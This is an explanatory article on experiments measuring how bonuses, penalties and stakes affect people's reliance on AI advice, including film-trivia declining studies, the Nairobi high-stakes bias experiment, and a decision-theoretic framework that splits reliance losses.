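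The varying-bonus group was also slower, finishing 23.6 pictures on average compared with 25.4 without a bonus, and it reported more mental strain. Multiplying pictures by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the varying bonus, 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. The varying-bonus group therefore had the highest accuracy but the fewest correct answers in the five minutes. Which payment worked best depends on whether an unfinished picture matters as much as a wrong one.

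### The difference a bonus makes

A bonus affects reliance through the difference between what people expect to earn by checking the AI's answer and by relying on it. The advertised sum can be a poor guide to that difference. In Filiz and colleagues' business experiment, for example, the €1 bonus made the better adviser worth only 10 cents more. In the picture experiment, all three groups could earn £1.80, but the varying bonus gave people a strong reason to solve some pictures themselves and a reason to accept the AI's answer on others.

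The two bonuses also rewarded different things. The maze bonus rewarded a correct answer however people reached it, so it raised their stakes in being right. The bonus for independent work also depended on the method people chose, so they could lose it by accepting a correct answer. Its effect on reliance therefore does not show how people respond when mistakes have worse consequences, and comparing the two experiments by the size of their payments would be misleading.

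The maze experiment also does not show that people will keep checking more as the sums grow. The model predicts no further change once the difference exceeds the cost of effort.

The AI's accuracy matters as much as the bonus. In the maze experiment, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so a 50-cent bonus made a perfect check worth 12.5 cents. If a researcher doubled the bonus to $1 but used an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, the same check would be worth 2 cents.

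## Charging for wrong answers when people may decline

Unlike the maze and picture experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) always let people say that they didn't know, and charged some of them for wrong answers. In its five online experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about films. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The paper had not yet passed peer review when Capraro discussed it in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*.

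### Questions the AI got wrong

The questions concerned small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. In most of the experiments, participants with AI could click to see an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, but they never learned the model's name. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in Study 1a, so the later studies used three stored answers per question and showed one at random. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but participants who asked the AI might read that she drives a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo or a Fiat 600.

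If an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" and copy its answers are delegating sensibly, so a fall in declining is no cause for concern. But copying an AI that is nearly always wrong makes people less accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because of the AI's errors, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their results.

The experiments show that deferring to this AI was harmful, but they don't show that participants had good reason to doubt it. Nobody told them that the AI was unreliable, and someone who believed it was right 75% of the time would expect to earn 5 cents by copying an answer and nothing by declining. That belief was not absurd, because when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right on the others.

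### Declining when nothing is at stake

Participants in Studies 1a and 1b received a flat fee of £0.30. In Study 1a, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. Study 1b repeated Study 1a with the stored answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

Participants typed their answers, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand, counting "I don't know", blanks and random typing as declining, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. A blank can mean that someone has decided they don't know enough, or that they can't be bothered. Without AI, a blank is the easiest response, but with AI a bored participant can copy something instead. Participants may therefore have declined less often with AI partly because it made answers easier to give. Marcoccia and colleagues favour the explanation that a fluent answer lowers the point at which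 people feel they know enough, but they did not test this.

### Ten cents either way

Studies 2 to 4 randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, and to receive either the flat fee alone or the fee plus the 10-cent gains and losses. Declining earned nothing, so with equal gains and losses, answering raised expected earnings only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer next to every question, as a search engine puts an AI summary above its results, so participants could not choose whether to consult it.

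| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, flat fee | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2, gains and losses | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3, flat fee | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 3, gains and losses | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Study 4, flat fee | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4, gains and losses | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

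AI advice nearly eliminated declining in every comparison, even when wrong answers cost money and even when participants had not asked for it. It also reduced the number of correct answers, so it must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own.

Participants did not keep to the threshold. If they had answered only when they had a better than even chance of being right, more than half of their answers would have been correct. In the groups with gains and losses, people without AI were right on 42% to 45% of the questions they answered, and people with AI were right on 15% to 18%.

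### What the answers cost

Calculating expected earnings requires knowing whether "correct" is a share of all six questions or only of those a person answered. It is more likely a share of all six, because otherwise anyone who declined every question would have no score, and only one of the 2,508 participants in Studies 2 to 4 lacks one. Questions neither answered correctly nor declined were then answered wrong, and expected earnings per question are 10 cents × (share correct − share wrong). In Study 3, for example, people without AI who faced gains and losses answered 26.9% of questions correctly, declined 40.7% and got 32.4% wrong, so they lost about half a cent per question.

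The table gives the average result in cents per question. For the flat-fee groups, it shows what they would have earned under the same rule.

| | No AI, flat fee | No AI, gains and losses | AI, flat fee | AI, gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −7.9 | −6.4 |
| Study 3 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −7.7 | −6.0 |
| Study 4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −8.4 | −6.4 |

Every group would have done better by declining every question. Over six questions, people who could both gain and lose money lost an average of 36 to 39 cents with AI and 3 to 7 cents without it. If "correct" were a share of answered questions only, the loss without AI would rise to about 2.7 cents per question, still less than half the loss with AI.

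Participants may never have paid these losses. Marcoccia and colleagues do not say whether a negative total reduced the £0.30 base pay (about 40 cents). They recruited through Prolific, an online platform that describes bonuses only as additions to the normal payment. Prolific's *Can researchers offer gift cards or vouchers as payment?* also sets a minimum of £6 an hour, or £0.30 for three minutes. So the researchers probably treated a negative total as zero.

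In that case the threshold of 0.5 would not apply to participants who realised that their total couldn't fall below zero. Suppose someone declines five questions and has a 30% chance of being right on the sixth. If losses count, answering it loses 4 cents on average. If the total can't fall below zero, answering earns 3 cents on average, because a wrong answer costs nothing. Participants who believed the stated rule would still have had a reason to decline.

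### Confidence above the threshold

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. These ratings may help explain why charging for errors had so little effect on people with AI.

| | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, flat fee | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| No AI, gains and losses | 37.7 | 33.4% |
| AI, flat fee | 75.9 | 10.0% |
| AI, gains and losses | 73.5 | 17.3% |

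Average confidence was close to average accuracy without AI but far above it with AI. Anyone who is 73.5% sure of an answer should give it under this payment rule, so people with AI mostly acted in line with their confidence, and their mistake was being overconfident. A charge for errors can't make people decline an answer they firmly believe, but a larger charge might make them decline answers they are less sure of. If a wrong answer had cost 30 cents, the threshold would have been 0.75, just above the average confidence, and more of these participants would have had reason to decline.

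People without AI made a different mistake. Those who faced gains and losses answered 79% of the questions. Their average confidence in the answers they gave was at most about 48, and it was that high only if they rated their confidence at zero whenever they declined. So they gave at least some answers that they thought were more likely wrong than right.

### Reminders and confidence ratings

Stakes can only affect people who remember them. In Study 2, participants read the payment rule once, before the first question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that some had forgotten it, and that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged people to guess. In Study 3, they put a reminder of the rule next to every question and dropped the ratings. Without AI, the rate of declining rose with gains and losses from 17.3% to 21.1% in Study 2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.253), and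 from 31.7% to 40.7% in Study 3 (p = 0.022).

The researchers changed both the reminders and the confidence ratings between the two studies, but the ratings probably explain why people declined so rarely in Study 2. The flat-fee groups saw no reminders in either study, yet they declined 17% of questions with ratings and 32% without. In the three other studies without ratings, people with no AI and a flat fee declined 34% to 44%. People who have to say how sure they are of an answer may feel that they ought to give one.

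The payments may have had the same effect in Studies 2 and 3. The increase was 3.8 percentage points in Study 2 and 8.9 in Study 3, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In Study 4, the groups without AI followed the same procedure as in Study 3, but the increase was only 4.8 points (p = 0.238). Averaging all three studies, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives an increase of about 6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10.

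The reminders are a more plausible explanation among people with AI. Gains and losses raised the share of questions they declined by 0.4 percentage points in Study 2, 6.2 in Study 3 and 6.0 in Study 4, and chance would not usually produce so large a difference between Study 2 and the later studies. For a flat fee, these groups declined only 1% to 2% of questions whether or not they gave ratings, so the ratings hardly affected their baseline. Still, rating confidence in an AI's answer might make the payment rule less effective. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test all four combinations of reminders and ratings.

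### The prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that charging for wrong answers would make people decline more often, but that the increase would be smaller with AI because a fluent answer on the screen would be hard to resist. The increase was 3.4 points smaller with AI than without it in Study 2, 2.8 points smaller in Study 3 and 1.2 points larger in Study 4. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that AI and stakes acted largely independently.

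Combining the three studies gives a difference of about −2 points, with an interval from −6 to +2. The effect of stakes without AI was only about 6 points, so these results don't rule out that AI substantially weakens it.

Whether the effect was larger with AI also depends on how one measures it. In Study 3, gains and losses made people decline more questions. The share declined rose by about a quarter without AI and more than quadrupled with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%. The two increases are similar in percentage points, but on the odds scale the effect was clearly larger with AI, the opposite of the prediction.

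### Ignoring the advice

Gains and losses also changed how people used the AI. In Study 2, they requested its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 under a flat fee. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. Their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points in all three studies. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected more of it.

Two of the 18 stored answers, a white uniform and a green turtle, match the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every answer would score about 11%, or 6% if the researchers marked the uniform wrong because the AI had added blue trim. The flat-fee groups with AI scored about the same, between 7% and 10.5%. Gains and losses closed roughly a third of the gap between these groups and people who faced the same payments without AI.

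Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. In Studies 3 and 4, gains and losses did not improve accuracy among people without AI, which suggests that the money led few of them to search online. But in Study 2 their accuracy rose by almost 6 points, so some may have searched or tried harder.

These results come from trivia questions with no practical use, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. The sums were also small, although the maximum gain of 60 cents was more than the base pay. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, might bring the rate of declining closer to what it was without AI.

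The AI's advice on the film questions was almost always wrong, so any fall in reliance looked like an improvement. In the picture experiment by Holstein and colleagues, bonuses reduced reliance most where the AI was more accurate than the participants. The film questions are also limited because they could not have revealed this kind of harm.

### Puzzles with an AI that is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) could test for this drawback. In its third experiment, 450 people attempted seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on six of the puzzles, but not on the other one. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random.

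About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback. Shaw and Nave mention no charge for wrong answers, and without one the confidence threshold for answering is zero. They did not measure declining.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
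|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's wrong advice after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the AI's right advice after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The accuracy figures include people who did not consult the AI. With a bonus and feedback, participants rejected wrong advice more often and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still followed most of the wrong advice they read.

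Shaw and Nave's design can't show how much of this was due to the bonus, because nobody received the bonus without feedback, and feedback alone could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. Some of the gain also had little to do with the AI, since accuracy rose by 22 points on the puzzle without the AI and by 15 points when the AI was set to be wrong.

That rise without AI contrasts with the film experiments, where gains and losses did not improve unaided accuracy in two of three studies. This is probably because people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, but can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen. When wrong answers to the film questions carried a penalty, most people without AI could protect themselves only by declining.

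## Very large payments in decision experiments without AI

No single answer in the maze, picture or film experiments was worth more than 50 cents. Economists have long objected to laboratory research on human error that people would make far fewer mistakes with serious money at stake, and a critic could say the same of these experiments. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this objection in *Cognitive Biases* by offering students more than a month's income for a right answer.

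### A month's income for a right answer

The experiment's 1,236 participants were college students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford such payments. The standard bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), and the very high bonus was 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month.

The researchers chose four well-known biases that produce clearly wrong answers:

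- Base-rate neglect: 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer? The answer is 7.8%, but most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare cancer is. Another version gives counts of women and a diagram instead of percentages.
- Failure to test a rule properly: participants choose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. One version uses numbers and colours, and another asks who in a bar might be drinking under age.
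- Trusting a first idea: a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- Anchoring: participants see an irrelevant number before estimating a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and their estimates drift towards that number.

Each student answered two questions on one bias without a bonus, then two on another bias for either the standard or the very high bonus. The researchers picked one of the two later questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right.

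### More time but few more right answers

The very high bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question than the standard bonus did. The table gives average times and accuracy, calculated from the published estimates.

| Task | Seconds, standard bonus | Seconds, very high bonus | Correct, no bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, very high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
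| Base rates, counts | 369 | 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 175 | 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, drinking age | 106 | 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| Bat-and-ball puzzles | 157 | 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |

On the anchoring task, students spent 121 seconds with the larger bonus and 98 with the smaller one, but the irrelevant number influenced them as much. Raising that number by 10 raised their estimates by about 5 with either bonus.

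The larger bonus significantly improved performance only on the bat-and-ball puzzles, and even that result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks. The evidence against a benefit is strongest for the abstract problems, where Enke and colleagues can rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. For base rates presented as counts, a gain of up to 18 points remains possible, which would raise accuracy from 25% to 43%. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because everyone in a session had the same bonus but the analysis did not account for differences between sessions. The column without a bonus is also less reliable, because those questions always came first.

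Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. If the extra minute caused the gain, that minute was worth 65 shillings on average with the very high bonus (13,000 × ½ × 0.01), about a sixth of a day's median income. Yet no student used all 100 minutes available. They may have seen no way to improve their answers, or thought the answers were already right. Their average confidence was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the card tasks and the bat-and-ball puzzles.

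Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these errors come from not knowing how to approach the problem. Their results surprised other researchers. The 68 people they asked to predict the results, mostly experimental economists, forecast on average a 25% improvement from no bonus to the standard bonus and another 25% from the standard bonus to the very high one.

### What a payment has to do

Experimental economists have explicit rules for when a payment counts as a proper incentive, which Vernon Smith, one of the field's founders, set out in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Two of them matter most here. The reward must depend on what participants do, in a way they understand, so a fee for turning up does not count. It must also be large enough to outweigh the personal burdens of choosing well, such as the effort of thinking.

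By these conditions, the flat fee that Bean and colleagues paid was not an incentive to answer correctly, and the one-cent maze bonus was probably too small to be one. The Nairobi bonus seems to have met both conditions. Two thirds of the students later recalled the exact amount on offer, and they took longer to respond, which suggests they believed they would receive it.

Participants can still answer carefully in an experiment that does not meet Smith's conditions, because they may want to do well for reasons other than pay. In Nairobi, students took about as long without a bonus as with the standard one. But with a fixed fee, the researcher does not know what participants are trying to achieve, or how much a mistake matters to them.

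### When a mistake costs almost nothing

Even a generous prize can fail to outweigh effort if a careless answer earns nearly as much as a careful one. Suppose a researcher asks how likely an AI's answer is to be correct, and pays according to a quadratic rule with a top prize of $1. A participant who reports the probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the AI is right and 1 − r² dollars if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected payment is

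p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so participants earn the most on average by reporting honestly, and misreporting costs them the square of the error. When the truth is 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns 84 cents on average and reporting 0.7 earns 83, a loss of one cent for being off by ten percentage points. Reporting 0.5 loses nine cents. If it takes a minute to work out whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.8, few people will find it worthwhile. With a $100 prize, the error of ten percentage points would cost $1.

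Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, raised this problem about experiments in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Participants bid more than theory predicts for people who care only about their average profit. Harrison argued that researchers should judge a bid by the expected money it loses, and that by this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the theory. For example, if four bidders each value an object at a random amount between $0 and $10, the theory predicts that a bidder who values it at $5 will bid $3.75. Bidding $4 instead lowers her expected profit from 15.6 cents to 15.2 cents if the others follow the theory.

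Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose experiments Harrison had criticised, replied that he had looked only at typical bids, which rarely win and therefore lose little. In one series of their experiments, participants would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment by bidding as the theory predicts, but they earned only $22.48. Bids also stayed above the prediction when payoffs were multiplied by as much as 20. James and Reagle (2008) recall the further objection that carelessness alone should produce bids on both sides of the prediction, whereas the actual bids were not spread evenly around it.

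This dispute does not refute Harrison's general point, even if that point does not explain overbidding. In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (1994), Harrison turned the point into a rule that researchers should report how large a difference in pay participants must notice and care about, and for what range of such thresholds the design gives them enough reason to choose well.

The Nairobi payments rose sharply near the right answer but were flat further away. For the base-rate problem above, an answer within two points of 7.8% earned the full bonus and any other answer earned nothing, so improving from 80% to 20% did not raise a student's pay. Counting only right answers might have hidden some progress, but Enke and colleagues also measured how far answers were from the truth, and the very high bonus did not bring them closer.

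### Where payment helps and where it hurts

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of pay for performance, including none. Most often, higher pay did not change average performance, which is consistent with the Nairobi result. They describe their review as informal and did not choose the studies at random, so simple counts of results would be misleading. The examples are more useful because they suggest when pay improves performance.

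Payment helps when trying harder is enough to do better. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people read a list of 28 checks that accountants use. On average, people paid per item later recalled 12.0 of them, and people paid a flat fee recalled 9.8. When they only had to recognise the items on a new list, the difference was much smaller (16.3 versus 15.8), presumably because extra effort adds little to recognition.

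Payment can hurt performance when people need an unusual idea. Glucksberg offered prizes for solving a puzzle quickly. When a visual clue made the puzzle easy, the prizes cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. On a hard version, they raised the average from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes, and fewer people found the solution. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who try harder may persist with the obvious approach. They also warn that many of the studies in which payment did harm have unclear results and need replication.

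Steeper payoffs, the remedy for Harrison's problem, also have mixed results. Drago and Heywood had people choose a number when the best choice was 37. When choosing 37 instead of zero earned 9 cents more, the average choice in the last reported round was 48.7. When it earned 84 cents more, the average was 37.2 and the choices varied far less. Irwin and colleagues found that raising the penalty for a $1 error from 1 cent to 20 cents did not significantly change the average error in people's bids, but halved their spread. Camerer and Hogarth found this narrower spread in many studies, probably because paid participants give fewer thoughtless answers. A study of reliance on AI that reports only the average could miss such an effect.

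Camerer and Hogarth also found that paying participants something instead of nothing mattered more often than raising existing pay. They report no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated violations of rational choice. They propose that referees who reject a study for not paying participants should have to cite evidence that payment matters in similar tasks, and that researchers should test more than one level of pay where the evidence is mixed.

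### What changes when people have an AI's answer

Part of this applies directly to AI advice. When people can't improve their answers by trying harder, as seems true of the intensive-care predictions and the film questions, offering a month's income would probably achieve little more than a small bonus would, unless they could look for help elsewhere.

But the Nairobi students had no adviser, so they could save effort only by trusting their own first idea. Someone with an AI can copy an answer in seconds, and that answer may be better than their own. Low stakes therefore have a more predictable effect on people with AI advice, because careless users will mostly end up with the AI's answer, while careless bidders in an auction might bid too much or too little.

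Advice can also make effort more productive, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If an AI claims that the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110, and anyone can add the two and see that the total of 120 is wrong. The base-rate problem has no such quick check for someone who doesn't know the method. A large bonus should therefore reduce overreliance more on the ball puzzle than on the base-rate problem. A researcher could test this by repeating the Nairobi tasks with a mixture of right and wrong AI advice.

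The experiment also lasted less than two hours, and each student answered only two questions for a bonus. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people who face high stakes for longer can practise, take classes or seek advice. A hospital that keeps losing money through misread scans can train its staff to check the AI, so the small gains in Nairobi may understate the effect of lasting stakes.

Two older studies in the review are closer to studies of AI advice, because participants had a formula or a score to guide them. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours, and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. People who earned 10 cents a trial used the formula less than unpaid people and were right less often, by three to six percentage points (the review gives two sets of figures). Ashton asked people to predict the credit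 ratings of company bonds. Among people with no decision aid, a prize for the best performers raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. Among people who had a helpful score for each bond, the prize lowered the average from 6.38 to 6.04.

Ashton's prize went to the top two of 51 people, which may explain part of the result, because someone who only follows the score cannot beat others who do the same. The 10-cent payments involved no contest, so this explanation does not fit them. Higher stakes may therefore make people reject good advice because they want to contribute something themselves, even when they would earn more by accepting it.

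## Re-analysing reliance studies by what was left to gain

To say that people would have earned more by accepting advice, a researcher has to know what the advice was worth to them. Most reliance studies never calculate this. They count how often participants accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, which does not show how much better anyone could have done with the information on the screen. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares what participants earned with what an ideal user of the same information would have earned. This comparison requires a task with a best answer that participants could in principle work out.

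### What makes a decision problem well defined

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what such a task needs. (Hullman and Hartline also co-wrote the paper on reliance.) One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight with the help of an AI that predicts delays. It has five elements:

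- The state is the uncertain fact that matters, here whether the flight will be delayed.
- The signals are the information participants see, here the flight's details and the AI's prediction.
- The actions are the available choices, here to book or not.
- The payoff is what a participant gains or loses for each combination of action and state.
- The prior is how common each state is before anyone sees a signal. Participants also need some idea of how closely the signals track the state.

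The problem is well defined if someone who understood all this perfectly could identify the action with the highest average payoff. Researchers should then judge participants by whether they chose that action, not by how things turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

Studies can easily leave out the prior. In the imaginary study, participants lose 50 cents for each wrong choice, so they should avoid any flight that is more likely than not to be late. They are told that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed, which is the prior. The AI also shows a confidence figure, but Hullman and colleagues consider it too ambiguous to make up for the missing rate. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all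 flights are late, the prediction is right 80% of the time and the participant should not book. If only ten flights in 100 are late, the AI predicts a delay for eight of those and for 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Its prediction of a delay is then right only 31% of the time, and the participant should book. Two sensible people with different guesses about the delay rate could therefore make opposite choices, and a researcher could call one of them overreliant for wrongly guessing a rate that the study didn't provide.

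Some of the payment and description experiments come closer to this standard than others. Filiz and colleagues told students each adviser's success rate and what success would pay, so the business decision was well defined. In the film experiments, some participants were told exactly what an error would cost, but none were told how reliable the AI was.

### How many experiments qualify

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In seven, participants gave only impressions or preferences, such as reactions to recommended music. The other 39 had right and wrong answers, and researchers used all 39 to draw conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

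| | Yes | In some conditions or experiments | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave participants enough information to identify the best answer | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Used the same rule to pay participants and to judge them | 7 | 1 | 25 | 6 |

At least 14 of the 39 studies paid participants a flat fee. Hullman and colleagues conclude that over 70% of the studies gave participants no opportunity to do well by the researchers' own measure. They count the four unclear studies as failures. If those four are not counted as failures, the figure is 64%.

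Another common fault was telling participants how accurate the AI had been on earlier test data, then showing them cases on which its accuracy was different. Researchers run this risk whenever they pick cases because the AI fails on them.

A study that falls short can still show that AI made people more accurate, if it randomly assigns them to work with or without AI and the group with AI gets more answers right. But it can't show that the group without AI decided badly given what it knew.

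Two of the audit's authors divided the papers between them and discussed the difficult ones, but they report no agreement rate. The sample ends in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so the proportions may have changed.

### Three payoffs and two losses

Guo and colleagues treat a person with an AI adviser as choosing between the answer they would have given alone and the AI's. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer.

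Consider 100 yes-or-no decisions worth one point each. The numbers are averages over many participants.

| | Decisions | AI right | Person right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| They disagree, AI confidence high | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| They disagree, AI confidence low | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The *baseline payoff* is what an ideal decision-maker earns by always following the same adviser, whichever is better overall. Here the AI is better, and always following it earns 80 points.

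The *best achievable payoff* is what an ideal decision-maker earns by using all the information available at the time to choose the better adviser in each case. This decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high and the person when it is low, which earns 55 + 18 + 13 = 86. The best achievable payoff can never be less than the baseline, because the ideal decision-maker can ignore useless advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a related model and adds that the gain shrinks as the AI and the person draw on more of the same information.

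The difference between the two payoffs, Δ = 86 − 80 = 6, is all that combining human and AI judgement could add.

Suppose participants follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and earn 81 points. An ideal user would follow it in only 20, so participants rely on it too much. To work out how many points are lost this way, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal user would earn if they also had to follow the AI 30 times. That user would follow it in the 20 high-confidence cases and ten of the low-confidence ones. They would be right in 18 of the high-confidence cases, 3.5 of the ten low-confidence cases where they follow the AI, and 6.5 of the ten where they follow the person. With the 55 points from agreements, that makes 83.

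The shortfall of five points then splits into two parts, each as a share of Δ:

- reliance loss = (86 − 83) / 6 = 3/6, from following the AI too often or too rarely
- discrimination loss = (83 − 81) / 6 = 2/6, from following it in the wrong cases

The remaining 1/6 is what participants gained over the baseline.

The usual method, which judges each case by its outcome, would record nine errors of reliance for an ideal user who earns 86, because that user still accepts two wrong answers from the AI and rejects seven right ones. More refined measures have the same problem. One described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) is the share of cases in which people abandon a wrong first answer for the AI's right one. The ideal user does so in 18 of 25 cases, or 72%, and cannot do better without knowing the answers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems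 in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must allow for how little people know when they decide.

Someone can also rely on the AI at the ideal rate and still perform poorly. A person who follows the AI in ten high-confidence and ten low-confidence disagreements has the ideal rate and no reliance loss, but earns only 75 points, fewer than if they had copied the AI every time. Their discrimination loss is 11/6, or about 183%, because a loss can exceed 100% when someone does worse than the baseline.

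### Why the ratios hide the size of the stakes

If every payoff is multiplied by 1,000, so that each decision is worth 1,000 points, the baseline becomes 80,000, the best achievable payoff 86,000, the payoff at the observed reliance rate 83,000 and the observed payoff 81,000. The reliance loss is 3,000/6,000 and the discrimination loss 2,000/6,000, the same as before. In general, multiplying every payoff by k makes each loss k × (difference) / (k × Δ), and k cancels. Adding a fixed fee to every payoff also changes neither loss, because the fee cancels when one payoff is subtracted from another.

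The ratios are useful for comparing behaviour between studies that pay in cents and studies that pay in dollars, because they show which group came closer to the best it could do. But they don't show how much was lost through errors. In the worked case, participants would lose five cents over 100 decisions at one cent a point and $50 at $10 a point. The ratios would be the same at both rates, and also in a hospital where each point stood for a patient's life.

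Expressed in money, Δ also shows how much reason participants had to think about the advice. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical study that pays 50 cents for each of 20 correct decisions. At the rates in the worked case, participants would earn an average of $8.00 by always copying the AI and $8.60 by using it perfectly, a difference of only 60 cents. Harrison's complaint about auctions applies here too, and Hullman and colleagues make a similar point in reply to researchers who doubt that payments affect behaviour.

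Dividing by a small Δ also makes the ratios unstable. If the best achievable payoff were 80.5 instead of 86, a one-point shortfall would be a 200% loss.

### When one error is worse than the other

Making one error worse than the other can change the best action. Hullman and colleagues give a second payoff rule for the flight example, with amounts that could be in dollars.

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
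|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

Avoiding a punctual flight leaves the traveller 1.00 worse off than booking it, and booking a delayed one leaves them 1.80 worse off than avoiding it. The cost ratio is therefore 1/2.8, or about 36%, and booking is better only if the chance of a delay is below that. A traveller who faces a 40% chance of delay should book under the simpler rule, where both errors cost 50 cents, but not under this one.

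The ideal reliance rate changes too. Suppose the 100 decisions in the worked case are about whether a patient needs urgent care, with 20 points deducted for a missed emergency and one for a false alarm. In every disagreement, the AI's answer is "not urgent" and the person's is "urgent".

| | Cost of following the AI | Cost of following the person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 high-confidence disagreements | 2 misses, 40 points | 18 false alarms, 18 points |
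| 20 low-confidence disagreements | 13 misses, 260 points | 7 false alarms, 7 points |

The ideal user now never follows the AI when they disagree, even though the AI is right in 90% of the high-confidence disagreements. If instead the AI says "urgent" and the person doesn't, the ideal user follows the AI in all 40 disagreements. The ideal rate of reliance can thus be 0%, 50% or 100% with the same AI, the same person and the same accuracy.

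In both versions with unequal costs, always trusting one adviser is as good as choosing case by case. Δ is then zero, and the two losses are undefined because calculating them would mean dividing by zero.

The framework can also understate the best achievable payoff when one kind of error is penalised more than the other, because it only allows a choice between the two advisers' answers. Suppose both advisers say "not urgent" in all 60 cases where they agree, and five of these patients have an emergency. Accepting the shared answer loses 100 points for five misses, whereas sending all 60 to hospital loses 55 points for 55 false alarms. A person would therefore do better by overruling both advisers.

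### Three published studies re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three experiments. They report the payoffs in charts without exact values, so readers can tell only the order and rough size of the differences.

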